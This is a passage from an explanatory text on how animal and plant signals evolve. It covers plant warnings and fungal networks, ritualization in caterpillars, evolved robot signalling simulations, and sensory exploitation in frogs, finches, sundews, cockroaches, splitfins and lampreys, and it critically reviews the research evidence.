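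A small example shows why selection removes warnings from this model completely. Suppose three plants share a patch and would each produce 10 seeds if there were no attacks. An attack reduces a plant's output by 2 seeds, preparing defences reduces it by 1, and giving a warning reduces it by 1. Without a warning, each plant produces 8 seeds and can expect one of the three places in the next generation. If the first plant warns the others, it produces 7 seeds and they produce 9 each. There are still only three places, so the first plant can now expect 3 × 7/25 = 0.84 of a place, and each neighbour can expect 1.08. Even if giving a warning did not reduce output, the first plant's expected share would fall to about 0.92 of a place.

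In the example, warning the neighbours doesn't benefit the first plant's genes even if the neighbours are relatives, which often carry the same genes. The neighbours together gain exactly the 0.16 of a place that the first plant loses, and unless they are genetically identical to it, this gain is worth less to its genes than the loss. Staying near relatives doesn't help when it also means competing with them. Scott and colleagues got the same result when seedlings moved before competing for places and when plants competed over fertility instead of survival.

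Warnings can evolve in the model if something breaks this link between helping and competing. Plants could warn close relatives but compete with others, though this is unlikely for organisms that can't move. They could also direct warnings at their kin, but biologists disagree about how well plants can do this. Scott and colleagues also suggest testing whether a warning could benefit the plant that sends it by reducing the number of herbivores nearby. Animals can avoid the problem more easily. Relatives can help each other while young and disperse before they compete. An alarm call may also protect the caller, because it usually comes before the predator strikes.

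Plants in the model can also give false alarms. If a false alarm in a year with no attack uses up half a seed of the sender's output and makes each neighbour waste a whole seed on defences, the sender produces 9.5 seeds to the neighbours' 9, and its expected share rises from 1 place to about 1.04. False alarms can therefore spread at first. But as they become common, plants that ignore alarms do better than plants that respond, and once no plants respond, the sender loses half a seed and gains nothing. In other systems, false alarms can last longer if they stay rare, because receivers still do better by responding. For example, fork-tailed drongos, African birds, often warn meerkats of real predators and occasionally give a false alarm to steal the meerkats' food.

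Even if plants don't send warnings, their neighbours might still pick up a cue. Because this cue helps an attacked plant's competitors, Scott and colleagues asked whether the plant would evolve to hide it. It would if a neighbour gained more from defending itself, *d* − *s*, than the plant lost by hiding the cue. But damaged plants release many different chemicals into the air and soil, and suppressing all of them may be impossible or may harm the plant more than it helps. The cue then survives for the same reason that the mammal's carbon dioxide does. Scott and colleagues think this probably also applies to the volatile compounds that Artiga contrasts with pollen. These compounds meet Artiga's extra condition for signals, but they are still only cues if plants didn't evolve to release them because of their effect on neighbours.

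In the University of Oxford's *Plants are more likely to be ‘eavesdroppers’ than altruists*, Toby Kiers, one of the three researchers, compares the plants to gossiping neighbours, one of whom may be eavesdropping. This use of "eavesdropping" is looser than the one above, since there may be no signal to overhear.

The fungus's interests differ from the plants' because it trades with all the plants in its patch and doesn't compete with them for places. It therefore benefits when they are in good condition. If the fungus in the example warned the two neighbours, the average plant in its patch would produce about 8.7 seeds instead of 8. Selection favours monitoring and warning when the fungus gains more from the plants' better condition than it loses by monitoring and warning them. That is more likely when attacks do a lot of damage, when defences use few of the plants' resources and when the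 fungus has many plants to warn. False alarms never benefit the fungus, because they weaken its trading partners. In this explanation the fungus is both a receiver and a sender, since it reads a cue from one plant and sends a signal to the others.

In this model each plant has only one fungus, but real networks are more complicated. If several fungi shared the same plants, one might leave the others to provide the warnings. The models can show which explanations of the tomato experiments are consistent with natural selection, but not what actually happened. In forests, it is unclear how much communication between trees there is to explain. A review by Karst and colleagues found little evidence that trees communicate through fungal networks, and found that researchers tended to cite only the supporting results, according to Plantae's *Roots of misinformation on common mycorrhizal networks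 in forests*. Simard, Ryan and Perry (2025) replied to questions about this research in *Response to questions about common mycorrhizal networks*.

### Ritualization

The response to the attacked plant's cue helps its competitors, so selection would favour hiding the cue if that were possible. When the response helps the producer, selection can instead favour making the cue clearer. Biologists call this evolution of a cue into a signal ritualization.

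Many threat displays probably began as movements that animals made when preparing to attack, such as getting into position and exposing their teeth or claws. At first, these movements had no effect on rivals. But they tended to occur just before attacks, so a rival that backed away when it saw them avoided injury. Selection spread this response, and the movements became a cue.

Once rivals respond to these movements, an animal that bares its teeth a little earlier or more obviously may drive its rival off without a fight. Selection therefore favours clearer movements because of their effect on rivals, and this makes them a signal. Eventually the animal may bare its teeth even when it isn't about to bite. This last step is known as emancipation. In *Proposing a neural framework for the evolution of elaborate courtship displays*, Schwark, Fuxjager and Schmidt (2022) describe it as the signal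 separating from its original triggers and becoming attached to new ones, such as the presence of a possible mate.

Ritualization helps explain how signalling can start. In *How do communication systems emerge?*, Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues (2012) showed mathematically that a population in which nobody signals or responds can be stable, as pooling can, even if communication would benefit everyone. Ritualization avoids this problem because the act already exists for another reason. Signalling can also start from an existing response, but Scott-Phillips and colleagues found that this requires stricter conditions and expect it to be rarer.

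Evidence for ritualization usually comes from comparing related species, because the early stages no longer exist. *The evolutionary origins of ritualized acoustic signals in caterpillars* (Scott, Kawahara and colleagues, 2010) makes one of the most detailed comparisons, in the family that includes the warty and masked birch caterpillars. The masked birch caterpillar defends a shelter of leaf and silk. When an intruder arrives, the resident drags a pair of hard, oar-shaped bristles at its rear end across the leaf, and drums and scrapes with its jaws. The intruder usually leaves.

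Other species in the family have a pair of legs where the masked birch caterpillar has its oars, and they use these legs to walk. Scott and colleagues built a family tree from the DNA of 36 species in the family and 7 others. They calculated a 99.9% probability that the common ancestor of the family's two largest groups in the study had these legs. When the masked birch caterpillar scrapes, it also pulls its rear segment forward, as it would in part of a step, but stays where it is.

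They then compared the scraping with the behaviour of *Tethea or*, a relative that still has the legs. A resident *T. or* caterpillar crawls towards an intruder and often pushes it with its head. Crawling takes 17 separate movements of 10 body segments, while scraping takes 5 movements of 4 segments. Scraping also makes stronger vibrations than crawling, and the caterpillars repeat it faster and more regularly. In 13 filmed encounters, no masked birch caterpillar pushed, hit or bit its opponent.

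*Tethea or* is a living relative, not an ancestor, so its behaviour is only a guide to what the ancestor did. The comparison also doesn't establish the second step, because Scott and colleagues detected the vibrations of crawling with a laser but didn't test whether caterpillars use them. The 2026 research on footsteps provides some of the missing evidence, since it indicates that caterpillars in the same family can use vibrations to tell who is approaching. However, warty birch caterpillars already signal by vibration, so their sensitivity to footsteps might have evolved after the signals rather than before.

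Learning can produce a similar change within one animal's life. *Studies of the Behavioral Sequences* quotes the zoologist Desmond Morris, who used "ritualization" only for the evolved change and called the learned version "stylization". Learning seems unlikely to explain the caterpillars' scraping, because *Buzzing boundaries* (2025) reports that larvae already use the oars to signal in their first stage after hatching.

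### How much a cue changes

Ritualized signals tend to be more uniform than the behaviour they came from. Morris thought that a signal has to be constant enough to recognise but may also need to vary with the animal's state, and he called the usual compromise "typical intensity". Maynard Smith and Harper suggested that signals may also be uniform because a standard display makes competitors easier to compare. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* objects that instincts with no signalling function can be just as uniform. Uniformity alone is therefore poor evidence that an act is a signal, although Maynard Smith and Harper could still be right, because uniformity could have different causes in different behaviours.

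Signals also differ in how far they exaggerate the original cue. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, asked why a peacock's tail has become so extravagant when many other signals remain modest. In their model, each male has a quality *q* that matters to females but that they can't see. They can see another trait *a*, such as the length of his tail. Even if no female were watching, better males would have somewhat longer tails, because the best length for flying rises with quality:

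*n*(*q*) = *a*ₘᵢₙ + *β*(*q* − *q*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *n*(*q*) is the best tail length for a male of quality *q*, and *a*ₘᵢₙ is the best length for the worst male, whose quality is *q*ₘᵢₙ. The slope *β* is how much the best length increases with each unit of quality, so it measures how strong a cue tail length is to begin with. In suitable units, a male's fitness is

*w* = exp[*p* − ½(*a* − *n*(*q*))²]

where *p* is the quality that females judge him to have. He gains from seeming better than he is but loses by having a tail that is too long or too short for flying.

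Biernaskie and colleagues found that weak cues (small *β*) become much more exaggerated than strong ones. For males well above the minimum quality, the extra tail length approaches 1/*β*, so tails end up about half a unit longer than is best for flying if *β* is 2, and about 2 units longer if *β* is 0.5. When *β* is small, a poor male can pass for a better one by growing a slightly longer tail, which does him little harm, so better males have to grow even longer tails to stand out. When *β* is large, a poor male would need a tail far too long for him, so better males can stay close to their best length for flying. A strong cue can therefore become a signal while hardly changing, which makes such signals difficult to recognise.

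### Robots that used their timing

The simulation in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* shows how a cue can affect which signal evolves. Displaced communication is communication about something that isn't present, as when a honeybee returns to the hive and dances to tell other bees where it found flowers. Arthur Bernard and his colleagues evolved simulated robots to study how such communication might begin.

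Two robots, a sender and a receiver, started each trial in a nest on a circular track. Five food sites were spaced around the rest of the circle, and only one contained food in each trial. The sender could detect the food on reaching the right site, but the receiver couldn't. When both were in the nest, the sender could produce a signal of any amplitude between 0 and 1, and the receiver could detect it. Each trial lasted 100 time steps, and the pair's score was the share of the last 20 steps that the receiver spent at the food. Every pair had five trials, one with the food at each site.

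A small neural network controlled each robot, and the network's connections depended on the robot's artificial genes. The researchers ran 40 separate populations of 1,000 pairs for 25,000 generations. The first generation had random genes. After that, robots from higher-scoring pairs were more likely to pass on their genes, with occasional mutations.

When the researchers blocked the signal, scores stayed close to 0.2. Most receivers went to the same site in every trial, so they found the food in one of their five trials. The others moved slowly past all the sites. With the signal available, the average score reached 0.472, and 68% of receivers found the food in at least two of the five trials.

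The researchers had expected senders to use a different amplitude for each site, but amplitude hardly varied with the food's location. The sender's movements could also have conveyed the location by changing when the signal began and how long it lasted. A sender that found food near the nest could return sooner, so the receiver would detect its signal earlier. The sender could also stay in the nest with the receiver for longer, so the signal would last longer. The researchers tested all three possibilities by changing one thing at a time in the evolved robots.

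| What the researchers changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Made the amplitude the same for every food site | No significant change (0.471 against 0.472) |
| Shifted the time at which the receiver first detected the signal | Significant drop in 38 of 40 populations |
| Kept the sender in the nest once it had arrived, which changed the signal's duration | Significant drop in 21 of 40 populations |

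Twenty populations did worse after either of the last two changes, so they relied on both arrival time and duration. In the one remaining population, neither change made a significant difference.

The populations' histories suggest that arrival time came first as a cue. On average, scores rose above 0.2 only 1.4 generations after arrival times began to depend on the food's location, so the cue stage was very short. It was also less natural than in bees. A bee returns sooner from nearby flowers because it is collecting food for its colony, whether or not other bees notice when. The simulated senders had no such use for food. Their score depended entirely on the receiver, so selection could shape their arrival times for communication as soon as receivers responded.

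The researchers then ran 40 new populations in which every sender had to move at the same speed and in the same direction, so timing couldn't carry any information. All 40 evolved to use amplitude, and their average score was 0.510, significantly higher than 0.472. Amplitude seems to have been the better channel, though the fixed movement may also have raised their scores, since these senders didn't have to evolve a way of travelling around the circle.

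Amplitude was much slower to evolve. Populations that couldn't use timing took 42 times as many generations on average to pass 0.2 as those that could, with a range of 20 to 5,000 generations. Senders' movements already connected timing with the food's location, so receivers only had to start using it. For amplitude to work, senders first had to vary it with the food's location by chance, and receivers then had to respond before that variation disappeared.

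None of the populations that used timing ever switched to amplitude, although they had most of the 25,000 generations to do so. Bernard and his colleagues think that switching would have required a period of lower scores, because whichever of the sender and receiver switched first would do worse until the other switched too. In principle, a sender could have kept its timing and added differences in amplitude. But the receiver detected both through the same input, so changes in amplitude might have disrupted its response to timing.

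In this simulation, the sender and receiver came to rely on the easily available cue before the better signal could evolve, even though their interests were the same. The paper suggests that similar accidents of history may help explain why related species sometimes signal differently. For example, *Anolis* lizards with different evolutionary ancestors have evolved different signals under similar selection pressures.

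## Sensory exploitation and how it can become communication

Sensory exploitation starts from a response that animals already have for some other reason, whereas ritualization starts from an act. Males of *Corynopoma riisei*, a small freshwater fish, have an ornament on the gill cover that looks like an ant, and females react to it as they would to food. Male lyrebirds imitate alarm calls when a female is about to leave their courtship arena, which makes her stay. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) gives both examples. The females' responses presumably evolved because real ants are food and real alarms often mean danger, and males gain by triggering these responses.

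A sender can exploit a receiver without imitating anything, because animals have perceptual biases, meaning they respond more strongly to some kinds of stimuli than to others. Many leaf-eating insects land more readily on yellow surfaces than on green ones, so a yellow object can attract them even if it looks like nothing they have met before. A sensory trap is more specific, because the sender imitates a particular stimulus, such as an ant, to which the receiver responds adaptively in another setting.

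Mimicry is a broader term that overlaps with sensory traps. According to Tagawa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Do carnivorous plants exploit prey perceptual bias?*, it requires a receiver that associates a model with a particular outcome and a mimic that benefits from resembling that model. The fish's ant-like ornament and the anglerfish's lure seem to meet this description, but a yellow object that attracts insects simply because it is yellow does not.

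All three usually start out as coercion. Strictly speaking, the first male with an ant-like spot belongs under side effects, because selection hasn't shaped a new mutation for anything. If the spot attracts females and he has more offspring because of it, selection spreads the spot for its effect on them. It then becomes coercion, because the females' response still evolved for ants. The lyrebird is harder to place, since the female's response did evolve for alarm calls. His imitation is coercion if it counts as a different act from the calls he copies, but a false signal if it counts as another alarm call.

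Coercion in this sense does not necessarily harm the receiver. Male fiddler crabs build hoods of sand that attract females, and Fissette and colleagues note that the hoods also give females cover from predators. A female might therefore benefit from approaching a hood even if her attraction evolved before any male built one.

The classification changes once selection acts on the response because of its effects in the new setting. Suppose females that approach spotted males find mates sooner and leave more offspring than females that don't. Selection then maintains the response partly because responding to the spot benefits females, so the spot becomes a signal even if its appearance hasn't changed.

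### Testing which came first

Sensory exploitation requires the response to be older than the trait that triggers it. If females of several related species prefer a trait that their own males lack, they probably inherited the preference from an ancestor that lived before the trait evolved.

Two other explanations of female preferences predict instead that a preference will occur mainly in species whose males have the preferred trait. In Fisherian selection, females that prefer long tails, for example, tend to have sons with long tails and daughters that prefer them, so the trait and the preference spread together. In good-genes selection, females benefit from the preference because males with the trait tend to carry genes that help the females' offspring.

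The túngara frog is the most famous test case for sensory exploitation. A male's call starts with a whine that lasts about 0.4 seconds and falls from roughly 900 to 400 hertz. He can then add one or more chucks, which each last 10 to 20 milliseconds and are strongest at about 2,300 hertz. Males typically add chucks when they hear a rival or when a fertile female is present, according to *Environmental conditions limit attractiveness of a complex sexual signal*.

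Laidre and Johnstone report that chucks attract females of species whose males never chuck. The evidence goes back to the biologists Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand, who in 1993 added three túngara chucks to the call of *Engystomops coloradorum*, a related frog from Ecuador whose males only whine. Females preferred the call with the chucks. A possible reason lies in the frog's inner ear, where one organ detects low frequencies and another detects high ones. Researchers thought that whines stimulated only the low-frequency organ, while chucks stimulated the high-frequency one. The high-frequency organ is most sensitive at about 2,100 hertz in túngara frogs and 2,200 hertz in *E. coloradorum*, so its tuning could easily be older than the chuck.

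Later work cast doubt on this account. Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, tested *E. coloradorum* again, along with two other species whose males don't chuck. He placed each female between two speakers in a dark arena. One speaker played her own species' call, and the other played the same call with one túngara chuck at the end. He then combined his results with those of similar experiments on five other species or populations.

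| Frogs | Do males chuck? | Females that chose the call with a chuck |
|---|---|---|
| Túngara frog (*E. pustulosus*) | Yes | 3,135 of 3,662 |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 13 of 15 |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 15 of 22 |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 11 of 18 |
| *E. coloradorum* | No | 11 of 20 |
| *Physalaemus enesefae* | No | 12 of 27 |
| *E.* sp. D (not yet named) | No | 6 of 19 |
| *E. randi* | No | 5 of 19 |

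Females significantly preferred the chuck only in the two groups whose males produce it. In *E. randi*, they significantly preferred the call without it. Ron also used the frogs' family tree to estimate their ancestors' preferences and found no sign that the common ancestor of the genus preferred chucks. He concluded that the chuck and the preference evolved together, as Fisherian or good-genes selection predicts.

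The evidence against an older preference is weaker than it looks in the table. With 20 females, at least 15 have to choose the same call for the result to be significant, so an experiment of this size would miss a true preference of 65% about three times in four. Ron treated the preference as absent wherever the result wasn't significant, even at Puyo, where 15 of 22 females chose the chuck. He also had no data on preferences for about half the species in the genus. When he filled these gaps at random, the ancestor's preference was uncertain in all 20 attempts. The preference could still be older than the chuck within the smaller branch that contains *E. petersi* and the túngara frog. Using one of two methods, Ron estimated that 81% of females in that branch's common ancestor preferred chucks, but the result from the other method was inconclusive.

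Ryan and Rand may have got a different result for *E. coloradorum* because they added three chucks. One chuck increases the energy of that species' call by 29%, but three nearly double it, and frogs often prefer more energetic calls. If Ron is right about this, the females had an older bias towards energetic calls rather than chucks. A male could still exploit such a bias by adding a chuck, but a chuck adds only 7% to the energy of a túngara frog's call.

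The explanation based on the ear also has problems. Ron found that calls with chucks don't have a larger share of their energy in the range of the high-frequency organ than calls without them. *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* reports that an artificial chuck works even if it contains only low frequencies. The same study used a gene's activity to measure responses in eleven regions of the frogs' brains, and no region responded more to a whine with a chuck than to a whine alone. But half an hour of either call may have pushed the gene's activity to its maximum, which would hide any difference.

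Brand and Coleman (2025), in *From neurons to novelty*, still present the chuck as an example of sensory exploitation, but it would be safer to call it a disputed case. The dispute matters less to how the chuck is classified today, because females probably now benefit from their preference. *The mystery of language evolution* explains that they gain by mating with larger males, which fertilise more of their eggs. If selection maintains the preference for this reason, the chuck is now a signal, even if it began as coercion.

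### White dots and yellow leaves

Estrildid finches are a family of 134 small, mostly seed-eating species. About a quarter of them have white dots on their feathers. The dots are often similar in males and females, so female choice alone may not explain them. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* (Mizuno and Soma, 2023) proposes that both sexes already paid attention to small pale dots because they looked for seeds or, in some species, termites.

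To test this, Mizuno and Soma put 95 birds from 12 species, one at a time, in a cage with two printed patterns. One had white dots 2 millimetres across and the other had white stripes of the same width. They filmed each bird for an hour and counted how often it gazed at each pattern. Every bird was hungry on the first day and had food on the second.

Hungry birds directed an estimated 61.5% of their gazes at the dots, with a 95% interval of 50.7% to 70.3%. When the birds had food, the estimate was 56.1% and the interval included 50%, so they may have had no preference. The results didn't differ significantly between species with and without dotted feathers, or between termite-eaters and other species. We would expect this pattern if the bias were inherited. Mizuno and Soma put the probability that the family's common ancestor had the preference at 62.2% for hungry birds and 52.0% for fed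 ones.

A probability of 62.2% is only modest support. The link with hunger is also uncertain, because the hungry test always came first and the birds may have been less interested in the patterns on the second day. Looking at patterns on paper also doesn't show how a finch would treat a companion with dotted plumage. The study does make it plausible that the attention to dots evolved before the dotted plumage, but several species contributed only one or two birds, and all the birds had grown used to eating round seeds in captivity.

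Carnivorous plants exploit the senses of other species, and the insects' bias can be studied without a family tree of the plants. Tagawa and colleagues worked with *Drosera finlaysonii*, a sundew that catches insects on sticky yellow-green leaves. Aphids, whiteflies and many of their relatives find food plants mainly with a receptor for green light, and input from their blue receptor counteracts it. Yellow excites the green receptor strongly and the blue one only weakly, so these insects find yellow more attractive than the green of a normal leaf. The bias may help them find young or ageing leaves, which often have more nitrogen in their sap.

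Tagawa and colleagues argue that four conditions must hold for a predator to exploit a bias in its prey. The prey must have the bias independently of the predator, the predator must have a trait that matches it, the predator must catch this prey in the wild, and changing the trait must change the catch. Earlier studies had shown that the insects prefer yellow, so the researchers tested the other three conditions in a wetland on Kinmen Island, Taiwan.

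They photographed the sundews and nearby grasses and sedges, then calculated how strongly the leaves would excite the green and blue receptors in an aphid's eyes. The ratio of green to blue excitation averaged 2.90 for the sundews and 2.49 for the other plants. They also put out sticky cards on plastic plants for eight hours on each of two days, with 14 plastic plants for each colour. The ratio was 3.24 for yellow cards, 2.19 for yellow-green and 1.47 for green. They included white cards because these were the brightest.

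The yellow cards caught the most hemipterans, the group that includes aphids and whiteflies. Yellow-green cards came next, followed by green and white, so brightness alone doesn't explain the result. Card colour made no significant difference to the number of flies caught.

Real sundews also caught hemipterans, but the share of identified prey fell from 68.1% in 2024 to 30.7% in 2025, when most of the prey were flies. Flies made up a higher proportion of the plants' catch in 2025 than of the yellow cards' catch. Colour may therefore help attract hemipterans without explaining most of what a sundew eats. Scent might attract the flies, or whiteflies might decay quickly on the leaves and leave fewer remains to count.

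The cards caught insects without resembling any particular leaf, which suggests a general bias more than mimicry. Tagawa and colleagues don't rule out mimicry, however, and suggest comparing insects' responses to models of the sundew, a food plant and a plant the insects don't eat. If the insects landed on anything with a high enough green-to-blue ratio, whichever plant it resembled, that would support a general bias.

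The experiment also does not show whether the sundew's yellow colour evolved to attract insects. Sundews grow where nitrogen is scarce, and a lack of nitrogen may turn them yellow by reducing the chlorophyll they make. If so, attracting insects would have begun as a side effect. It would be coercion only if selection has since favoured yellower leaves because they catch more insects.

### What happens to the receiver

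An insect that dies on a sundew gains nothing from landing there, but insects may still go on landing on yellow things. Suppose an insect gains 1 unit of food from landing on a real yellow leaf and loses the equivalent of 50 units by landing on a trap. Landing is worthwhile on average as long as fewer than 1 in 51 yellow leaves are traps. Selection would favour insects that could tell the two apart only if the extra time or mistakes involved didn't reduce fitness more than the occasional death does. A response can therefore persist despite being exploited, because it is so useful elsewhere.

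Male German cockroaches seem to exploit females' taste for food while doing them little harm. A courting male raises his wings and exposes glands on his back, which release a mixture of sugars and fats. The female climbs onto him to eat, which puts her in position to mate. McPherson, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2022), in *Nutritional condition affects tergal gland secretion and courtship success of male cockroaches*, blocked the main gland openings of 20 males with glue. Only about one in ten of them mated, while all the males in two comparison groups of 20 did.

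The secretion may provide little nutrition. Starving females lived for 15.0 days on average if they could feed from males' glands and 13.2 days if glue blocked the glands, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But females might benefit by using the secretion to choose mates. About 74% of well-fed males mated, compared with 48% of males deprived of food for a week, and females fed for longer on the well-fed males. If well-fed males also make better mates, females that judge males by the secretion would have more successful offspring. Selection could then maintain the response for its role in mating as well as in feeding, which would make the secretion a signal. The experiments show that females discriminate between well-fed and hungry males, but not that their offspring benefit.

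Receivers can also evolve resistance. In some species of splitfins, or goodeids, a group of Mexican freshwater fish, males have a yellow band at the end of the tail. When a male quivers, the band looks like a wriggling damselfly larva, which females eat. Ron lists goodeids among the few animals in which a family tree indicates that the bias came before the trait.

Fissette and colleagues describe how this trap seems to have developed, drawing on studies by Constantino Macías Garcia and his colleagues. Females that chased tail bands caught less real food, so selection favoured females that needed a stronger stimulus to react. Males then evolved more conspicuous bands. Eventually females stopped treating the band as food but still used it to choose mates. Because producing a bright band uses up a male's resources, it now seems to give females some information about his quality.

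If this history is right, the band changed from coercion to a signal because females resisted it. While females bit at the band as food, they were using a response that had evolved for feeding on damselfly larvae. Once they responded to the band as a feature of males, and gained from doing so, selection had shaped a response to the band itself. This sequence is an inference from living species that differ in band size and female sensitivity, so its details could be wrong.

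### The sea lamprey's two responses

In sea lampreys, a sensory trap seems to have become a reliable signal, and the original response remains. Adults swimming into rivers to breed follow the smell of larvae, which indicates that a stream is a good place for young lampreys to grow up. One attractive substance in this smell is a bile acid called 3kPZS. Mature males release it from special cells in their gills, and it attracts females that are ready to spawn. Larvae of other lamprey species also release 3kPZS, but those species don't use it to attract mates, which suggests that the attraction to larvae came first.

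A female ready to spawn has a few days to a week to find a male. Larvae often live close to the nests, and following one by mistake could waste much of her remaining time. Larvae release large amounts of PZS, a substance related to 3kPZS, and males release very little. Earlier experiments had found that spawning females lose interest in 3kPZS when it is mixed with at least as much PZS, so they head for males rather than larvae.

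Fissette and colleagues tested whether females also make this distinction earlier, during migration. If these females behaved like splitfins, they would follow the larval mixture and ignore the male one. The researchers fitted females with electronic tags and released them at night in a Michigan river, about 250 metres below an island that split the water into two channels. They added different odours to the channels and recorded which way each female went.

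Migrating females were attracted both to a mixture with the larval ratio, ten times as much PZS as 3kPZS, and to one with the male ratio, a hundred times as much 3kPZS as PZS. They showed no significant preference when the two mixtures flowed down different channels. But they preferred the complete smell of larvae to that of males, although each was attractive on its own. Fissette and colleagues think the larval smell contains other attractive substances.

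Only 31 of the 140 females in the direct comparison of the two mixtures swam up and chose a channel, so the experiment could have missed a moderate preference. In some of the other tests, females tended to favour one channel regardless of the odour, though the statistical analysis allowed for this. Migrating females might also recognise males by a substance other than PZS. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the male smell still attracts migrating females than that they can't distinguish it from the larval smell.

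The two stages of a female's life belong in separate places in the table. For a spawning female, the male's odour is a signal, because males evolved to release it and females appear to have evolved a response that picks out males. A migrating female can't spawn yet, so a male gains little by attracting her. Her attraction to his odour may be a side effect of her response to larvae. If selection has also favoured following males because they tend to be in suitable streams, his odour is a cue for her.

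This mistake, if it is one, probably does her little harm. The river she swims up contains breeding males, so she can probably breed there. Female splitfins that mistook a tail for a larva lost food, so they were under stronger selection to change their original response. Fissette and colleagues suggest that many sensory traps may similarly do receivers little harm, especially when the imitation is imperfect and receivers can still recognise the real thing.

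### Starting from an act or a response

Blythe and Scott-Phillips compared the two ways signalling can begin, using a simulation in which agents with lights look for food on a grid. Each agent inherits four tendencies, and agents that eat more have more offspring. As described earlier, no communication evolved when all four tendencies began at zero. The other runs began with most of the tendencies already in place.

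| Starting condition | Uses its light | Light depends on food | Moves | Heads for lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action in place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reaction in place | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the action was in place, agents switched on their lights at food but stayed where they were. When the reaction was in place, they moved towards any light but never switched one on. Communication could evolve from either start, but did so significantly more often when the action came first. Both starts made communication easier to evolve, because only one of the four tendencies was missing. For example, agents that started with the reaction had never used their lights, but were already set to use them only at food.

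Blythe and Scott-Phillips suspected that the difference came from how useful the missing tendency was by itself. An agent that begins to move will sometimes find food even if nobody is signalling, whereas an agent that begins to switch on its light gains nothing unless others respond. Selection therefore favours movement from the beginning, and the agents' attraction to lights then turns this movement into a response.

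Their second experiment removed this advantage. At the start of each generation, the researchers gave agents extra food according to how readily they used their lights, matching the amount that agents with an equal tendency to move would find by wandering. Communication then evolved about as often from the reaction as from the action, and the remaining differences weren't statistically significant.

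When the reaction came first, unreliable lights were a further obstacle to communication. Preventing mutations from changing the link between lights and food made communication significantly more likely in this case. While lights are off, a mutation that breaks the link does no harm, so it can spread by chance and leave the lights uninformative when agents start using them. Preventing mutations in the attraction to lights made no significant difference when the action came first.

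None of these agents had a reason to deceive, because each could see the lights only of agents with the same inherited tendencies. Real sensory exploitation often involves conflict, as it did between the splitfins. The 2012 mathematical model by Scott-Phillips and colleagues allowed for dishonesty, and it gives another reason why signalling should start less often from a response. An animal that bares its teeth because it is about to bite already benefits from doing so, and its rival will evolve a response only if responding benefits the rival too. When a male exploits a female's interest in food, he benefits, but she may not gain anything by responding to him. The signal will last only if responding comes to benefit her, or if her response still benefits her overall because of its original use.

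In both models, starting from a response is harder, but for different reasons. The reason in the simulation depends on the details of the task. If lights had helped agents find food in the dark and movement had been useless without a light to follow, the order might have been reversed. The reason in the 2012 model is more general because it concerns who benefits before signalling begins.

Scott-Phillips's *The evolution of communication* predicts that communication will emerge only where cues or coercion came first. People seem to be an exception. Blythe and Scott-Phillips point to experiments in which pairs of people had no agreed signals and no obvious way to send one, much like the agents whose tendencies all began at zero. The pairs still invented a system, because each person could make it obvious that they were trying to communicate. Scott-Phillips and colleagues treat this as a third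 route to communication and think it may be limited to humans.

The prediction may also be too strong for simpler agents. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, robots that couldn't use their timing as a cue still evolved signals based on amplitude. Those robots began with random genes, which produced some accidental signals and responses that selection could act on, and they had far more time than the agents on the grid. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) models communication growing out of non-communicative behaviour, without the feedback about success that most theories rely on. This model also starts with existing behaviour, but it uses differences between individuals in place of the ready-made cue or response in the earlier models.

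## Whether sender and receiver must cooperate

In 1978 Dawkins and Krebs proposed that communication in general works much as sensory exploitation does. Animals have to respond to their surroundings, and on average they benefit from doing so. Other animals can then evolve to exploit these responses. Dawkins and Krebs called this communication. Scarantino illustrates their reasoning with a male bird in poor health. The male gains nothing by revealing his condition to females, so selection will favour whatever call gets them to mate with him anyway, perhaps a copy of a healthy male's call.

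Dawkins and Krebs argued against a view they attributed to earlier ethologists, that signals exist because sender and receiver both benefit from clear and accurate information. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, connect the dispute to a wider change in biology. Earlier researchers had often implicitly assumed that behaviour evolves for the good of the group or species. By the late 1970s most thought that selection acts mainly on individuals, so cooperation needed an explanation. The ethologist Robert Hinde replied in 1981 that Dawkins and Krebs had attacked a straw man. Ethologists had mainly studied displays by animals torn between attacking and fleeing, and such an animal can't signal its next move because it can't predict it. Searcy and Nowicki think Hinde had a point about what ethologists believed, but that the cooperative view, whoever held it, did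 not survive the criticism.

The 1978 paper also suggested that any information in signals was likely to be false and that biologists might do better to abandon the concept of information. This left receivers with little role except to be deceived. In a revised version published in 1984, Krebs and Dawkins described receivers as "mind-readers", meaning only that animals use regularities in each other's behaviour to predict what will happen next. A rival that backs away when an animal bares its teeth is a mind-reader in this sense.

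Mind-reading also makes manipulation easier. According to Krebs and Dawkins, a receiver whose senses are tuned to a sender gives that sender a way to influence its behaviour. They thought that once rivals respond to bared teeth, selection might make the display less informative, rather than clearer as the usual account of ritualization holds. This is because a dog's small natural lip movements show how ready it is to bite, while a fixed, exaggerated snarl hides this.

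Krebs and Dawkins (1984) expected conflict between sender and receiver to produce loud, bright, repetitive signals, like advertisements, because receivers resist them. Where both sides want the same outcome, they expected quiet signals, which they called "conspiratorial whispers", because the receiver has no reason to resist. Font and Carazo (2010), in *Animals in translation*, describe the result as a trade in which senders gain effects on receivers and receivers gain information. Either side can start it, since receivers can learn from being manipulated and senders can exploit being read. Each side then adapts to the other until the signal disappears or settles into a stable form.

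### The influence view

In *Redefining animal signaling*, Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010) returned to the approach of the 1978 paper and removed information from the definition. For them, an animal signals when it uses a specialised trait or behaviour, typical of its species, to influence what another individual does. The receiver need not have evolved to respond to the signal, and it need not benefit from responding.

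They also complain that biologists rarely say what they mean by information. Many cite Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, the source of the mutual information measure used earlier for hawks and martens. But Shannon's measure describes how closely events go together, not a message that a caller packs into a sound and a listener unpacks. Packing and unpacking would also require the two sides to have already agreed on a code, which they could do only by cooperating. Every signal would then have to start out honest, and deception could only come later. But sensory exploitation seems to show that signals can begin in other ways.

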